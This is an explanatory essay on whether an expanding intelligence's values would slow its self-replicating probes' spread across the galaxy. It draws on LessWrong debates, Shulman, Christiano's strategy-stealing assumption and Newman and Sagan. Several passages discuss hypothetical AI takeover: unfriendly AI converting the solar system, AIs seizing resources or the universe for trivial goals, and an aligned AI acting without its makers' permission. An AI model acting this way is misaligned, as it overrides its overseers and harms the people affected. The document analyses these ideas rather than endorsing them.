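# Whether values would slow a self-replicating intelligence's spread through the galaxy

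## What the disagreement is about

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself from local material. The copies then leave for other stars and do the same. Nobody has built one yet, and Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* notes that many people doubt anyone will. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) takes the opposite view and describes in some detail how a probe could make its copies from asteroids, which most star systems should have, according to the paper.

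If the machine works, one launch is in principle enough to fill a whole galaxy. If each probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation has over a hundred billion probes, which is about the number of stars in the Milky Way by the lower estimates. But the probes still have to travel to those stars. After the early generations, the systems near the origin already have probes, so growth can happen only at the outer edge, and the time the galaxy takes to fill depends on how fast that edge advances (the front speed). The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. A front moving at one per cent of the speed of light (0.01c) would cross it in ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old.

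The dispute is over whether a value-constrained expander's probes would spread through the galaxy materially more slowly than a self-maximiser's. A self-maximiser is an expanding intelligence whose only aim is to control or copy as much as it can. A value-constrained expander has goals that limit its own conduct or include things other than growth. It might, for instance, refuse to dismantle planets with life on them, or care about the welfare of the beings it meets.

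### The exchange on LessWrong

The disagreement was sharpest in a discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members write a good deal about artificial intelligence. The opening post began with probes that travel at one per cent of the speed of light and fill the galaxy in millions of years. It argued that an intelligence that only wants to grow can do this much more easily than one restrained by its makers, and should win if the two met. If such a self-maximiser had arisen anywhere in the galaxy during the last ten billion years or so, it would have turned the solar system into its own hardware by now, which has not happened. The post presented the empty sky as evidence against "unfriendly" AI in particular, because a "friendly" one has more rules to follow and might have left us alone.

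In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "friendly" for an artificial mind that is benevolent rather than uncaring or hostile. But an AI is friendly only relative to somebody's values. As one commenter on the post pointed out, an AI that faithfully served a species that eats babies would not be friendly to humans. The term "value-constrained expander" avoids this problem because it requires only that the expander's goals include some limit or some aim besides growth, no matter whose goals they are.

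The post also combined two independent claims: that a friendly AI would spread more slowly, and that it would spare inhabited systems when it reached them. An AI could spare inhabited systems and still spread as fast as any self-maximiser. The discussion below covers only the claim about speed.

A commenter replied that being good might hold an expander to 0.99999c while a less scrupulous one reached 0.999999c, but that nobody looking at the night sky could tell the difference. The commenter argued that a probe's "achievable engineering velocity" should be the same whatever utility function its builder has. (A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number.) Someone responded by asking what would happen if being a good person meant 0.01c.

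The arithmetic helps both the reply and the rejoinder a little. A probe at 0.999999c crosses 100,000 light-years in 100,000 years and about five weeks, and a probe at 0.99999c takes 100,000 years and one year. The difference of eleven months is negligible. At 0.01c the crossing takes ten million years, which is a hundred times as long but still short compared with the ten billion years that the post's author allowed. So the rejoinder's own figure would not explain an empty sky either, unless the expander set out quite recently. The rejoinder does show that the reply assumed a tiny penalty without arguing for its size. That argument has to come from the claim about engineering.

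Choosing speeds near c, the speed of light, also makes the reply look stronger than it is. The energy needed to bring a kilogram to speed v is proportional to γ − 1, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the Lorentz factor. This factor is about 224 at 0.99999c and about 707 at 0.999999c, so the faster probe needs about 3.2 times as much energy and arrives eleven months sooner. At these speeds, an expander could keep two-thirds of its energy for other purposes and lose almost no time. At 0.1c, where energy is roughly proportional to the square of speed, keeping back the same share would reduce the probe's speed by about 42 per cent.

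Other participants mostly sided with the reply. One observed that most systems have no life, and neither do most planets in our own, so a rule against consuming living worlds would seldom apply. Another suspected that a friendly AI would want to expand as hard as it could, if only to absorb any unfriendly ones it met. A third disagreed, noting that a utility function can include leaving things untouched, much as people set aside wilderness. The original poster eventually conceded that any difference in how friendly and unfriendly AIs spread is small compared with the evidence the empty sky gives against both.

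### The Fermi question

The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilisations if one can fill the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Its best-known form comes from the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who in 1975 started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from elsewhere on Earth now. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes the astronomer Jason Wright as calling this the most influential formulation of the problem. The speed of expansion matters to Hart's argument because he relied on the absence of visitors rather than of radio signals, and a civilisation may have set out but not yet had time to get here.

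The economist Robin Hanson recast the problem in 1998 by arguing that some step between dead matter and lasting, expanding life must be so improbable that almost nothing gets through. He called this obstacle the Great Filter, as LessWrong's *Great Filter* recounts. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which LessWrong member Thrasymachus posted in December 2012, explains why the filter cannot be unfriendly AI (UFAI) that destroys the civilisations that build it. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would itself be lasting, expanding life, and we do not see that either. EA Forum's *Great Filter* traces this observation to Katja Grace in 2010.

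The empty sky therefore counts against expanders of every kind, though not necessarily equally. Suppose that a self-maximiser that arose in the galaxy long ago would have reached and visibly altered the solar system by now with probability 0.999, and a value-constrained expander with probability 0.99. Finding the solar system untouched multiplies the odds that such a self-maximiser arose by 0.001, and the odds that such a value-constrained expander arose by 0.01. On these invented numbers, the post's author was right that the evidence favours value-constrained expanders over self-maximisers, by a factor of ten. Both hypotheses are still very unlikely, as the author came to accept.

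*Fermi's Paradox* makes an old objection to this style of reasoning. It argues that "aliens should be here" is a judgement full of assumptions, so one cannot reason backwards from their absence as one could if the word were "must". This is logically correct, but it is weaker against an argument about odds, which treats absence only as more or less surprising, not as a refutation. The objection does show where values could enter. If some civilisations are able to come but decide not to, or decide to come slowly, then "should" is too strong for them.

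Speed also bears on the Fermi question because it determines how long an approaching front is visible before it arrives. Light from the start of an expansion at distance D arrives after D/c, and the front arrives after D/w, where w is the front speed, so the most warning anyone can get is the difference between the two. For an origin 100,000 light-years away, that is 100 years if the front moves at 0.999c and 1.9 million years if it moves at 0.05c. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* thought that very fast expansion might therefore explain the quiet sky, since young civilisations would almost never see a front before it reached them. Another replied that if fast expanders were common, they would have taken most of the available places early on, so nearly all civilisations with empty skies would have arisen much earlier in cosmic history than ours. In either case, a slower expander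 stays visible for longer, provided its works are visible at all. This counts against the original post's assumption that self-maximisers would be more conspicuous.

### Achievable speed and chosen speed

The reply and the rejoinder are compatible because they concern different speeds. The achievable speed of an expansion is the fastest that physics and resources allow. The chosen speed is the one that the intelligence decides on. In writing about "achievable engineering velocity", the commenter claimed that the achievable speed of a self-replicating probe does not depend on its builder's goals. This claim, velocity independence, is hard to fault as a claim about achievable speed. The same engine with the same fuel can reach the same speed whether its builder has good values or is a paperclip maximiser (the stock example of an AI with a worthless goal).

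The saint would not necessarily use the engine in the same way. An expander able to travel at 0.999999c might wait at each star until it had checked every moon for life, or might think the energy better used at home. Velocity independence is compatible with both choices. The conclusion that values make no difference also requires the premise that expanders with different goals would all choose to go about as fast as they can. Facts about engines cannot establish that premise, because it is a claim about motives.

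A self-maximiser also has to choose how fast its probes travel. The energy that drives one extremely fast probe could instead launch several slower ones, and the fastest plan may not produce the most copies. We therefore can't assume that a self-maximiser would expand at the highest achievable speed, or that if an intelligence with other values expanded more slowly than that, its scruples would be the whole reason.

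The line between achievable speed and chosen speed is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Achievable speed depends on resources, and an expander that refuses to dismantle a planet for fuel has fewer of them. One could say that this refusal lowers its achievable speed, in which case velocity independence is false. Or one could count the planet as an available resource and say that the expander chooses to go slower. The second usage is more helpful because it treats every effect of values as an effect on chosen speed.

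### Cruise speed, pauses and the front

Both commenters argued about cruise speed, the speed of a probe between systems. The speed at which a galaxy fills is a different thing, because probes that hop from star to star have to stop and build. Suppose that each hop covers a distance x at cruise speed v, and that there is then a pause s, the time between a probe's arrival at a system and the launch of the next probes from it. One hop takes x/v years of travel and s years of waiting, and it moves the front forward by x. Dividing the distance by the time gives the front speed:

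w = x / (s + x/v)

If a probe travels at 0.1c in hops of 10 light-years and pauses for 100 years between hops, each journey lasts 100 years and each full cycle lasts 200. The front therefore advances at 10/200, or 0.05c. The pause halves the speed of the expansion without any change to the probe. Other pauses and cruise speeds, still with hops of 10 light-years, give the following results.

| Cruise speed | Pause | Time per hop | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
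|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 100 years | 1,100 years | 0.009c | 11 million years |
| 0.1c | 100 years | 200 years | 0.05c | 2 million years |
| 0.999999c | 100 years | 110 years | 0.09c | 1.1 million years |
| 0.1c | 10,000 years | 10,100 years | 0.00099c | 101 million years |
| 0.999999c | 10,000 years | 10,010 years | 0.001c | 100 million years |

When the pause is short compared with the journey, the front moves at nearly the cruise speed. When the pause is long, the front speed is close to x/s and the cruise speed hardly matters. With pauses of 10,000 years, making the probes ten times faster speeds up the front by less than one per cent. An expander with the best engines that physics permits could therefore still spread slowly if for some reason it paused for long periods. The formula assumes that the stars lie in a straight line, that every probe works and that every pause is the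 same length, and it leaves out the time a probe needs to speed up and slow down.

A civilisation could also send probes directly from one origin to very many distant targets instead of hopping. *Eternity in six hours* considers a launch of this sort, in which a civilisation sends a large number of replicating probes to other galaxies, with far more probes per launch site than earlier designs assumed. In a direct launch, the pause counts once instead of thousands of times. Crossing 100,000 light-years directly at 0.1c takes 1.01 million years, including a single delay of 10,000 years, while the hopping expansion in the table's fourth row takes 101 million. How much values can slow an expansion therefore depends partly on which method the civilisation uses.

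Some, including Carl Shulman, think values would not change the speed of expansion, because a probe's speed depends on engineering and expanders with very different goals have much the same reasons to hurry. Their opponents think a scrupulous expander would spread more slowly, because its values would lead it to pause for longer, take less or pass some systems by. On a third view, which Robin Hanson has modelled, the founders' wishes hardly matter, because the fastest-spreading colonists come to make up the leading edge, and this frontier selection determines the speed of expansion.

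## The case that values leave the speed unchanged

The argument that values would not change the speed of expansion has three steps. First, more matter and energy help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would all expand. Second, equally capable agents would find the same best probe designs. Third, whatever an agent wants to do with a star system can wait until it holds the territory, so its other aims need not slow its expansion. If every step holds, a value-constrained expander and a self-maximiser would differ only in what they do with a galaxy after filling it.

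### Why very different agents would expand

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He expected such tendencies, which he called "drives", to appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help achieve the final ones. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, better technology and more resources.

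Bostrom applied the thesis directly to self-replicating probes. An agent that can build one needs only a single successful launch to gradually settle a large part of the observable universe, assuming nobody lives there already. Because so little is required, even a slight benefit would justify going. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest other star systems, because it could use the extra resources to work out better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences. Bostrom expected the result to be a sphere of infrastructure growing at some fraction of the speed of light, until cosmic expansion put everything else out of reach.

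In a LessWrong discussion about the Great Filter, one participant reached a similar conclusion from the universe's limited supply of free energy, the energy available to do work. The participant argued that almost any goal would go better with more free energy, so an AI able to build self-replicating machines would spread at close to the speed of light. At the very least, in this view, it would turn off the stars or capture their output to avoid wasting it. Someone objected that an AI whose goal was to make gold ingots would run out of gold long before it ran out of energy. The reply was that it could use the energy to turn lead or bismuth into gold.

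The objector then turned to a smaller goal, arguing that an AI that wants a sandwich doesn't need the output of a star, because the most efficient way to get one is to go to a sandwich shop. Another participant answered that the AI could never be absolutely certain of success, and that taking over the universe would add a tiny amount of expected utility with no downside. Requiring the AI to get the sandwich quickly seemed safer to this participant, although an AI still running after the deadline might take over the universe to look for a way to travel back in time.

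This defence extends the argument to agents with very modest goals, but it gives them an extremely weak motive to expand. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It might keep acquiring resources forever to keep rechecking its count, but only if acquiring them had no relevant drawback, and a moral objection would be a relevant drawback. If holding the galaxy would improve an agent's prospects by one part in a billion, and the agent put the harm done in taking it at two parts in a billion, it would not expand. Instrumental convergence gives a strong reason to expand only to agents whose goals keep benefiting from more resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible or supporting as many happy people as possible.

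These arguments are intuitively compelling, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call them "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, which sets out to treat them formally. They are also arguments for expanding, and they support expanding fast only with the further premise that the agent would lose something by delaying. Bostrom's phrase "some fraction of the speed of light" does not specify the fraction.

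The free-energy argument gives an expander a reason to hurry, because stars burn their fuel whether or not anybody uses it. Within one galaxy, though, delay loses little energy. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so an expander that arrives ten million years late loses about a thousandth of the star's lifetime output. The risk that a rival takes the star first is a stronger reason to hurry.

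An agent's impatience can affect its choice of speed more than the starlight lost during a delay. Bostrom argued that an agent that discounts the future would not eventually stop expanding, because it discounts the resources that later probes will use as well as the value they will bring. The discount still affects how much the agent would spend on speed. If it values each year one part in a million less than the year before, a star system that it reaches after 100,000 years is worth about 90 per cent of the same system today, and one that it reaches after ten million years is worth about 0.005 per cent. An agent with no discount would regard the two as nearly equal. Patience is part of an agent's values, so in this respect values do affect the chosen speed. But patience has no obvious connection with benevolence, and an impatient benevolent agent might well spread faster than a patient self-maximiser.

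### Equal ability and the best design

The strongest version of velocity independence is that good values do not make an agent a worse engineer. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. If two equally intelligent agents know the same physics and look for the fastest probe they can launch with a given amount of energy, there is no reason to expect the benevolent one to find a slower design.

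But this argument assumes that both agents want the same thing from a probe. One might want the earliest arrival, another the most star systems per joule, and a third the fewest failures, and the best probe would be different for each. Bostrom similarly qualified his claims about technology in general, which is better or worse only relative to someone's final goals. The mechanised loom made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers may still have had good reasons to oppose it.

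Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's own site, gives a rule for dividing resources between competing uses, which it calls the resource balance principle. An agent should shift resources towards whichever use adds the most expected utility, until the last unit spent on each use adds the same amount. If U is expected utility and E is energy, the rule for an expander choosing between faster probes and everything else is

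∂U/∂E(speed) = ∂U/∂E(other uses)

A self-maximiser would use its energy mainly for more probes, while an expander that values happy people could also use it to support people at home. Early in an expansion, though, another probe would usually be the better use of energy even for the expander that values happy people, because it could secure a whole star system that supports many more people later. Both would therefore put nearly everything into spreading at first.

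Intelligences with different values might still balance speed against other uses of energy at slightly different points. The difference would cause almost no delay near the speed of light, but more at lower speeds. The balance also depends on whether the activity they value can wait. If it can't, the people at home would have a claim on the energy from the start.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman used a thought experiment to argue for waiting. Two advanced civilisations live near each other in an otherwise uninhabited universe and begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to enlarge their territory as quickly as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even negative welfare. Shulman asks how much of an advantage the Locusts have.

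Shulman argued that values would barely slow the spread. The Eudaimonians can also travel at close to the maximum speed until they get to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then divert resources to producing welfare. Their probes just need an instruction to do so eventually.

He then estimated how much data this instruction would add to what a probe must carry. A self-replicating probe needs an AI to guide it, astronomical data for navigation and a large store of technical knowledge, which together might fill many exabytes. Instructions to produce welfare might add only a billionth to this, or one gigabyte for every exabyte. An instruction to obey further orders that travel behind the frontier could be even shorter.

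A probe's engines, manufacturing equipment and protection against impacts could outweigh its memory by orders of magnitude and take correspondingly longer to build. Shulman concluded that the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth. While the Locusts covered ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by 0.01 light-years, a distance light travels in about four days. Chance differences in the distances between stars or in meteorite impacts would have a much larger effect.

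These figures are illustrative. Nobody has built such a probe, so nobody has measured the memory it needs or the weight of its other parts. Fortunately for the argument, it doesn't depend on their being accurate. Suppose that the welfare payload added one per cent to the probe's mass, which is ten billion times Shulman's trillionth. With a fixed launch energy and a speed well below c, speed is inversely proportional to the square root of mass, so the probe would travel about half a per cent more slowly. A crossing of the galaxy at 0.1c would take about 5,000 years longer on top of a million. If each heavier probe also took one per cent longer to build, the front would still lose less than one per cent of its speed. (Shulman relied on the accessible universe being finite as well, since over an unlimited distance even a trillionth would eventually tell.)

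Bostrom noted that an agent has a reason to simplify its goals when storing part of them takes more resources than the small chance of needing that part justifies. The Eudaimonians have little reason to discard the instructions they don't use during the journey, because they expect to need them in every system they settle and storing a gigabyte takes few resources.

Shulman applied the same argument to wasteful uses of resources. Locusts behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems to build rockets with a minute chance of catching up, or take apart clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations could help guide the colonists in the lead. He thought the Eudaimonians would do such things too, as long as the extra speed increased the total resources they could eventually turn into worthwhile lives. Speed would bring less benefit as the unclaimed territory ran out, so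 they could then stop and keep resources that the Locusts would have burned.

Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as aggressively as everyone else and then stop. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is a fair distinction, but it assumes that every copy of the probe keeps the instruction to stop.

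The wait may also be shorter than the thought experiment suggests. In an expansion by hops, a system that has launched its probes can do little more to advance the frontier, unless it can help probes that are already far ahead. Hanson cited his earlier discussion of colonies that turn to using their resources once they have fallen too far behind the frontier. Eudaimonians in such a system could start producing welfare at once without taking energy from the frontier. Their delay would be about the length of one pause, instead of the billions of years needed to reach the most distant galaxies.

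Another objection in the same discussion was that the probes might be sentient. If each one that ran out of energy felt something like death from starvation, expansion itself would cause suffering on an enormous scale. The Eudaimonians could not put off this suffering until after settlement, because travelling would cause it. Shulman answered that probes have to devote most of their mass to propulsion, fuel and protection, which leaves little room for computation. He thought that even if the control programs were about as badly off as they could be, the good that could be done with the far larger resources available after settlement would outweigh their suffering. That answer may satisfy an agent that compares total welfare, but an agent with a rule against creating suffering minds would have to find a probe design that avoided doing so, whatever the later benefits.

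### A benevolent agent's extra reason to hurry

Concern for others could even make an expander go faster, which is why one LessWrong commenter expected a friendly AI to hurry to absorb unfriendly ones. If it reached a star system late, an intelligence that mistreated the inhabitants or filled the system with suffering might already control it.

Suppose that a benevolent agent values a star system at 1 if it settles the system itself, 0 if the system stays empty and −1 if a hostile expander takes it. If the hostile expander takes the system, the benevolent agent loses 2. A self-maximiser, which cares only about its own copies, loses 1, because it values a system taken by the hostile expander the same as an empty one. Suppose also that a delay of ten million years gives the hostile expander a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the system, and that the only other loss is the thousandth of the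 starlight that burns away in the meantime. The expected loss from the delay is then about 0.003 for the benevolent agent and 0.002 for the self-maximiser, so on these invented numbers the benevolent agent has 50% more reason to hurry.

The benevolent agent's advantage depends on whom it expects to meet. If the rival were another civilisation of Eudaimonians, the agent might be content to let it have the system, and would then have less reason to race than a self-maximiser, which wants every system for itself. A value-constrained expander also need not be benevolent. If it merely obeys a rule against harming others and has no wish to prevent harm by third parties, the existence of Locusts gives it no extra motive to race. A self-maximiser also has its own reasons to pre-empt others. A participant in the gold-ingot discussion argued that a maximiser should reach other life forms before they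 became strong enough to resist.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed a general form of the argument. In his example, an unaligned AI (one that doesn't share human goals) controls one per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry we would expect humans to end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Christiano credited this reasoning to Jessica Taylor.

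The reasoning depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources have an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move is never a disadvantage, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Christiano explained in the comments that he was imagining an aligned AI that uses whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy, rather than one that watches the rival and copies it.

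Applied to the galaxy, the strategy-stealing assumption implies that an expander constrained by its values can spread as fast as one that only maximises copies of itself, if both start with the same resources. Shulman's Eudaimonians do this by following the Locusts' strategy until they hold the territory, which in this case is the flexible influence that the assumption describes.

Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, most of them concerned with who gains control on Earth before any expansion begins.

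| Possible failure | What could go wrong | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AIs, but only with goals they don't share | The most important failure |
| Value drift over generations | Later generations want different things | Not a large personal worry |
| Other alignment problems | Institutions with some goals are easier to build than others | Real, but less worrying than AI alignment |
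| Human fragility | An AI that must keep people alive is open to threats against them | Storing people for later revival would work, but most would hate it |
| Persuasion as fragility | Rivals manipulate the people whose wishes an AI follows | Isolation would help, at a high cost |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to spread by argument | More important than fragility |
| Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets a larger share | Possibly a big deal |
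| Recklessness | Some agents accept risks of destruction that others refuse | Probably not a big deal |
| Unity and coordination | Agents with simple, explicit goals form coalitions more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Influence over simulated civilisations changes the best strategy | No obvious effect on the assumption |
| Other preferences | Agents care about things besides long-run influence | Probably small, with low confidence |

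The last row bears most directly on value-constrained expanders. Christiano gave the example of an AI that spends all its resources on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. Starting from one per cent of the resources, the AI could end up with roughly ten per cent of the influence. Shulman's postponement would remove this difference in saving. But Christiano added that an agent may also have preferences about how it acquires resources, and that one without such scruples could pull ahead. If the scruples were strong, he thought, the assumption would probably fail unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous. Postponement would not solve this problem. An expander can wait until it has the galaxy to build happy cities, but respecting a planet's inhabitants constrains it during the expansion, when it would otherwise dismantle the planet.

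A cautious expander might also spread more slowly because it refuses to launch a probe design that a reckless one would risk. Christiano played down the importance of recklessness, arguing that extinction is much easier to cause deliberately than by accident. But his argument is about dangers on Earth, so we can infer little from it about the pace of a careful probe programme.

Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the comments, doubted that an AI could defer to its users and still compete. Christiano argued that users who expected rival AIs' resources to prove more useful would want their own AI to do what the rivals were doing, so an aligned AI should do no worse as long as it and its users understood this argument. Wei Dai answered that someone playing chess against a superhuman AI might know it was gaining better positions, but could do nothing about it short of handing every decision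 to an AI of their own that simply played to win. Whether a probe could expand as fast as a self-maximiser would therefore depend on how much it had to consult its makers. It could keep up if it was free to decide for itself, but not if it had to ask permission across interstellar distances.

Another of Wei Dai's objections resembles the worry about sentient probes. The best way to gain resources might involve running large numbers of programs that suffer, and a scrupulous agent could not copy this without causing the suffering it most wanted to avoid. A hostile agent might choose such a strategy because others would refuse to copy it. Christiano said it wasn't clear to him that anyone could do this deliberately. Neither estimated how much faster such programs would make an expander, so the objection shows only that copying could fail.

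Wei Dai also questioned the value of waiting, because some decisions might have to be made before an agent has done a certain amount of computation, however much time has passed. An agent that spent its effort on a race for resources could miss its chance to make them. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that ordinary work such as designing better cooling systems would do no harm, and that only thinking relevant to bargaining with other civilisations would matter. Christiano expected agents with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, but Wei Dai replied that coordination could be hard, "especially cosmic coordination". That weakens the proposal that a majority could crush the unscrupulous, since the majority would have to coordinate over many light-years.

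Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on. Readers of the post were more doubtful. The 23 who estimated the probability that he was right about this gave a median of 28 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 75. They were a small, self-selected group judging a claim mainly about the future of Earth, so their estimates are weak evidence about probes. Many of their possible reasons for doubt, such as persuasion and the difficulty of aligning AI, would not apply to an expander that already had stable goals and was ready to launch.

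Christiano's post discusses speed only briefly. He wrote that faster colonisation would give access to more resources, but that this did not seem a large consideration, because our decisions change the timing by decades while astronomical events take place over millions of millennia. That argument applies to when an expansion starts. An expansion that travels more slowly would lose more time with every hop between stars, and could fall behind by millions of years.

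### Which goals the argument covers

The argument gives good reason to think that expanders with equal intelligence and resources could spread equally fast. To show that they would, it needs their goals to benefit from more resources with no nearby limit, to lose little by waiting, and to permit the methods that expansion requires. The Eudaimonians meet all of these conditions because Shulman designed them to.

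An expander that wanted to relieve suffering wherever it found it would be a harder case for this argument. The creatures on a newly reached world would need help immediately, and no later benefit could undo what they suffered while waiting. The expander could still spread just as fast if helping took only a small part of the star system's resources, because some machines could stay to help while others built the next probes. The front would slow only if both tasks needed the same scarce equipment, or if the expander refused to leave until it had finished helping.

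A rule against taking inhabited planets satisfies most of the conditions, because the expander can still take everything else. Shulman's reasoning therefore applies in full to systems without life. The argument does not cover goals that forbid or cap expansion. Omohundro allowed for such goals from the beginning, saying that drives appear unless somebody counteracts them, and Bostrom allowed that an agent might have a final value that requires it to abstain from developing certain technologies.

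One participant in the original LessWrong exchange thought that such exceptions might be more common among agents with evolved values than among AIs with random goals, because evolution is more likely than chance to produce values such as restraint and respect for others' territory, which randomly chosen goals would seldom include. On this view, an AI that faithfully served its makers would be somewhat more likely to leave a galaxy alone. Another participant replied that the difference would explain little if both kinds of AI were very likely to fill their galaxies, and the first agreed.

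## The case that values would slow expansion

The case for slower expansion rests on goals that forbid growth, cap it, or attach conditions that take time to meet. The argument for equal speed leaves these goals out. An intelligence with such goals might never launch a probe, or might deliberate for a very long time before launching the first. It might keep its probes out of inhabited or wild systems, or require each copy to pass a check before launching others. It might also stop growing at a certain size, either to remain one coordinated agent or because a single star system gave it everything it wanted.

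The astronomers who first made the case had living colonists in mind, and they began with population growth.

### Newman and Sagan's slow front

Hart imagined ships leaving at 0.1c for the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years. If the colonies then sent out ships without pausing, colonists would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. In *Galactic Civilizations* (1978, published in *Icarus* in 1981), Newman and Sagan objected that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which settlement spreads. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the solar system. Each colony needed centuries or millennia before it could mount its own ventures.

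Newman and Sagan also argued that every long-lived society must limit its numbers. If humans kept multiplying at two per cent a year while spreading outwards at the speed of light, every habitable planet within their reach would be as crowded as Earth after about 500 years. The volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, and exponential population growth eventually exceeds that. Newman and Sagan therefore assumed that their colonists' numbers would grow very slowly or not at all.

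To find the front speed, they adapted equations that biologists had used for the spread of muskrats across central Europe after 1905. Let ρ be the density of the population at position r and time t. Then

∂ρ/∂t = γρ(1 − ρ/ρₛ) + D ∂/∂r[(ρ/ρₛ)ᴺ ∂ρ/∂r]

The first term on the right describes growth at rate γ, which slows to nothing as the population approaches ρₛ, the most that local resources can support. The second describes emigration towards emptier space, where D measures how readily people move and N how strongly crowding encourages them to. The solution settles into a wave that advances at a constant speed:

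w = k√(Dγ), with D = ψx²/6

Here ψ is the share of a world's population that emigrates each year, x is the distance between habitable worlds, and k is a number close to one (Newman and Sagan found about 0.7 for N = 1 and 0.45 for N = 2). In this model, only worlds near the edge send out colonists, because interior worlds have full neighbours and need their resources to maintain themselves.

They set x at about 10 light-years, growth at 0.01 per cent a year, and emigration at one person in a hundred million each year, roughly the rate if Earth launched a space city of 10,000 people every century. The front then moves at about 1 kilometre per second, compared with about 17 for Voyager 1. The nearest other civilisation would have to have lasted about 30 million years to have reached Earth.

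In a stricter version of the model, the total population never grows. The same number of people spread over more and more worlds, which reduces crowding and therefore the pressure to emigrate. With N = 2, the radius of the settled region grows as the eighth root of time, so the elapsed time must increase 256-fold for the radius to double. The nearest civilisation would need about 13 billion years to reach Earth, close to the age of the universe.

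Newman and Sagan thought their results depended only weakly on the numbers they chose. The expansion speed varies with the square root of the growth rate and of the emigration rate, so a hundredfold error in either changes the speed only tenfold. But machines could differ from their colonists in these rates by far more than a factor of a hundred. The table applies their formula, with k set to one, to three kinds of traveller.

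| Who is spreading | Growth per year | Share emigrating per year | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman and Sagan's colonists | 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.000004c | 24 billion years |
| Colonists who emigrate as readily as 18th-century Europeans did to North America | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.0007c | 140 million years |
| Machines that double their numbers every 70 years | 1% | 1% | 0.04c | 2.4 million years |

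The model fits the last row less well, since journeys between stars would take up much of the machines' time. The row still shows that the extreme slowness comes from colonists who rarely leave home and multiply very gradually. People have practical reasons for both, including the enormous cost of keeping a community alive between the stars. Self-replicating probes would behave this way only if somebody wanted them to, and a strict zero-growth rule would forbid them to replicate.

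Newman and Sagan thought a civilisation whose frontier advanced slowly might still send ships at more than 0.1c straight to targets that interested it. They suggested that nobody had visited Earth because nobody nearby knew of a reason to come, and that our radar and television signals might soon give them one.

### Whether only restrained societies last

Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that societies that settle disputes by violence do not survive long after inventing weapons that can destroy them. They concluded that the societies that live long enough to colonise much of the galaxy are the ones least inclined to conquer it. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued similarly in 1984 that only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive the limits of their home systems. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson quoted both passages as examples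 of astronomers relying on their own intuitions about how societies work.

Even if Sagan and Newman were right about which societies survive, their conclusion is only about conquest. A society could be peaceful enough to avoid destroying itself and still settle every lifeless system it could reach, because doing so would harm nobody. Their argument is also about groups that might fight each other, so it barely applies to a single artificial mind with one goal and no internal factions.

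Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, pointed to the exhaustion of resources rather than war. They proposed that we see no other civilisations because exponential growth, or other very fast growth, cannot last. Human populations that grow exponentially often use up what they depend on, as the Easter Islanders may have done before their numbers fell. Other populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have grown slowly and are no less intelligent. A civilisation in space might likewise start slowly, slow down later, or spread quickly and collapse. Dutil and Dumas (2009), in *Sustainability*, also argued that exponential growth could not continue for long, basing their argument on the solar system's resources. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) drew the implication that a surviving civilisation would probably keep its economy steady or shrink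 it, and would be too busy looking after its planet to do anything conspicuous.

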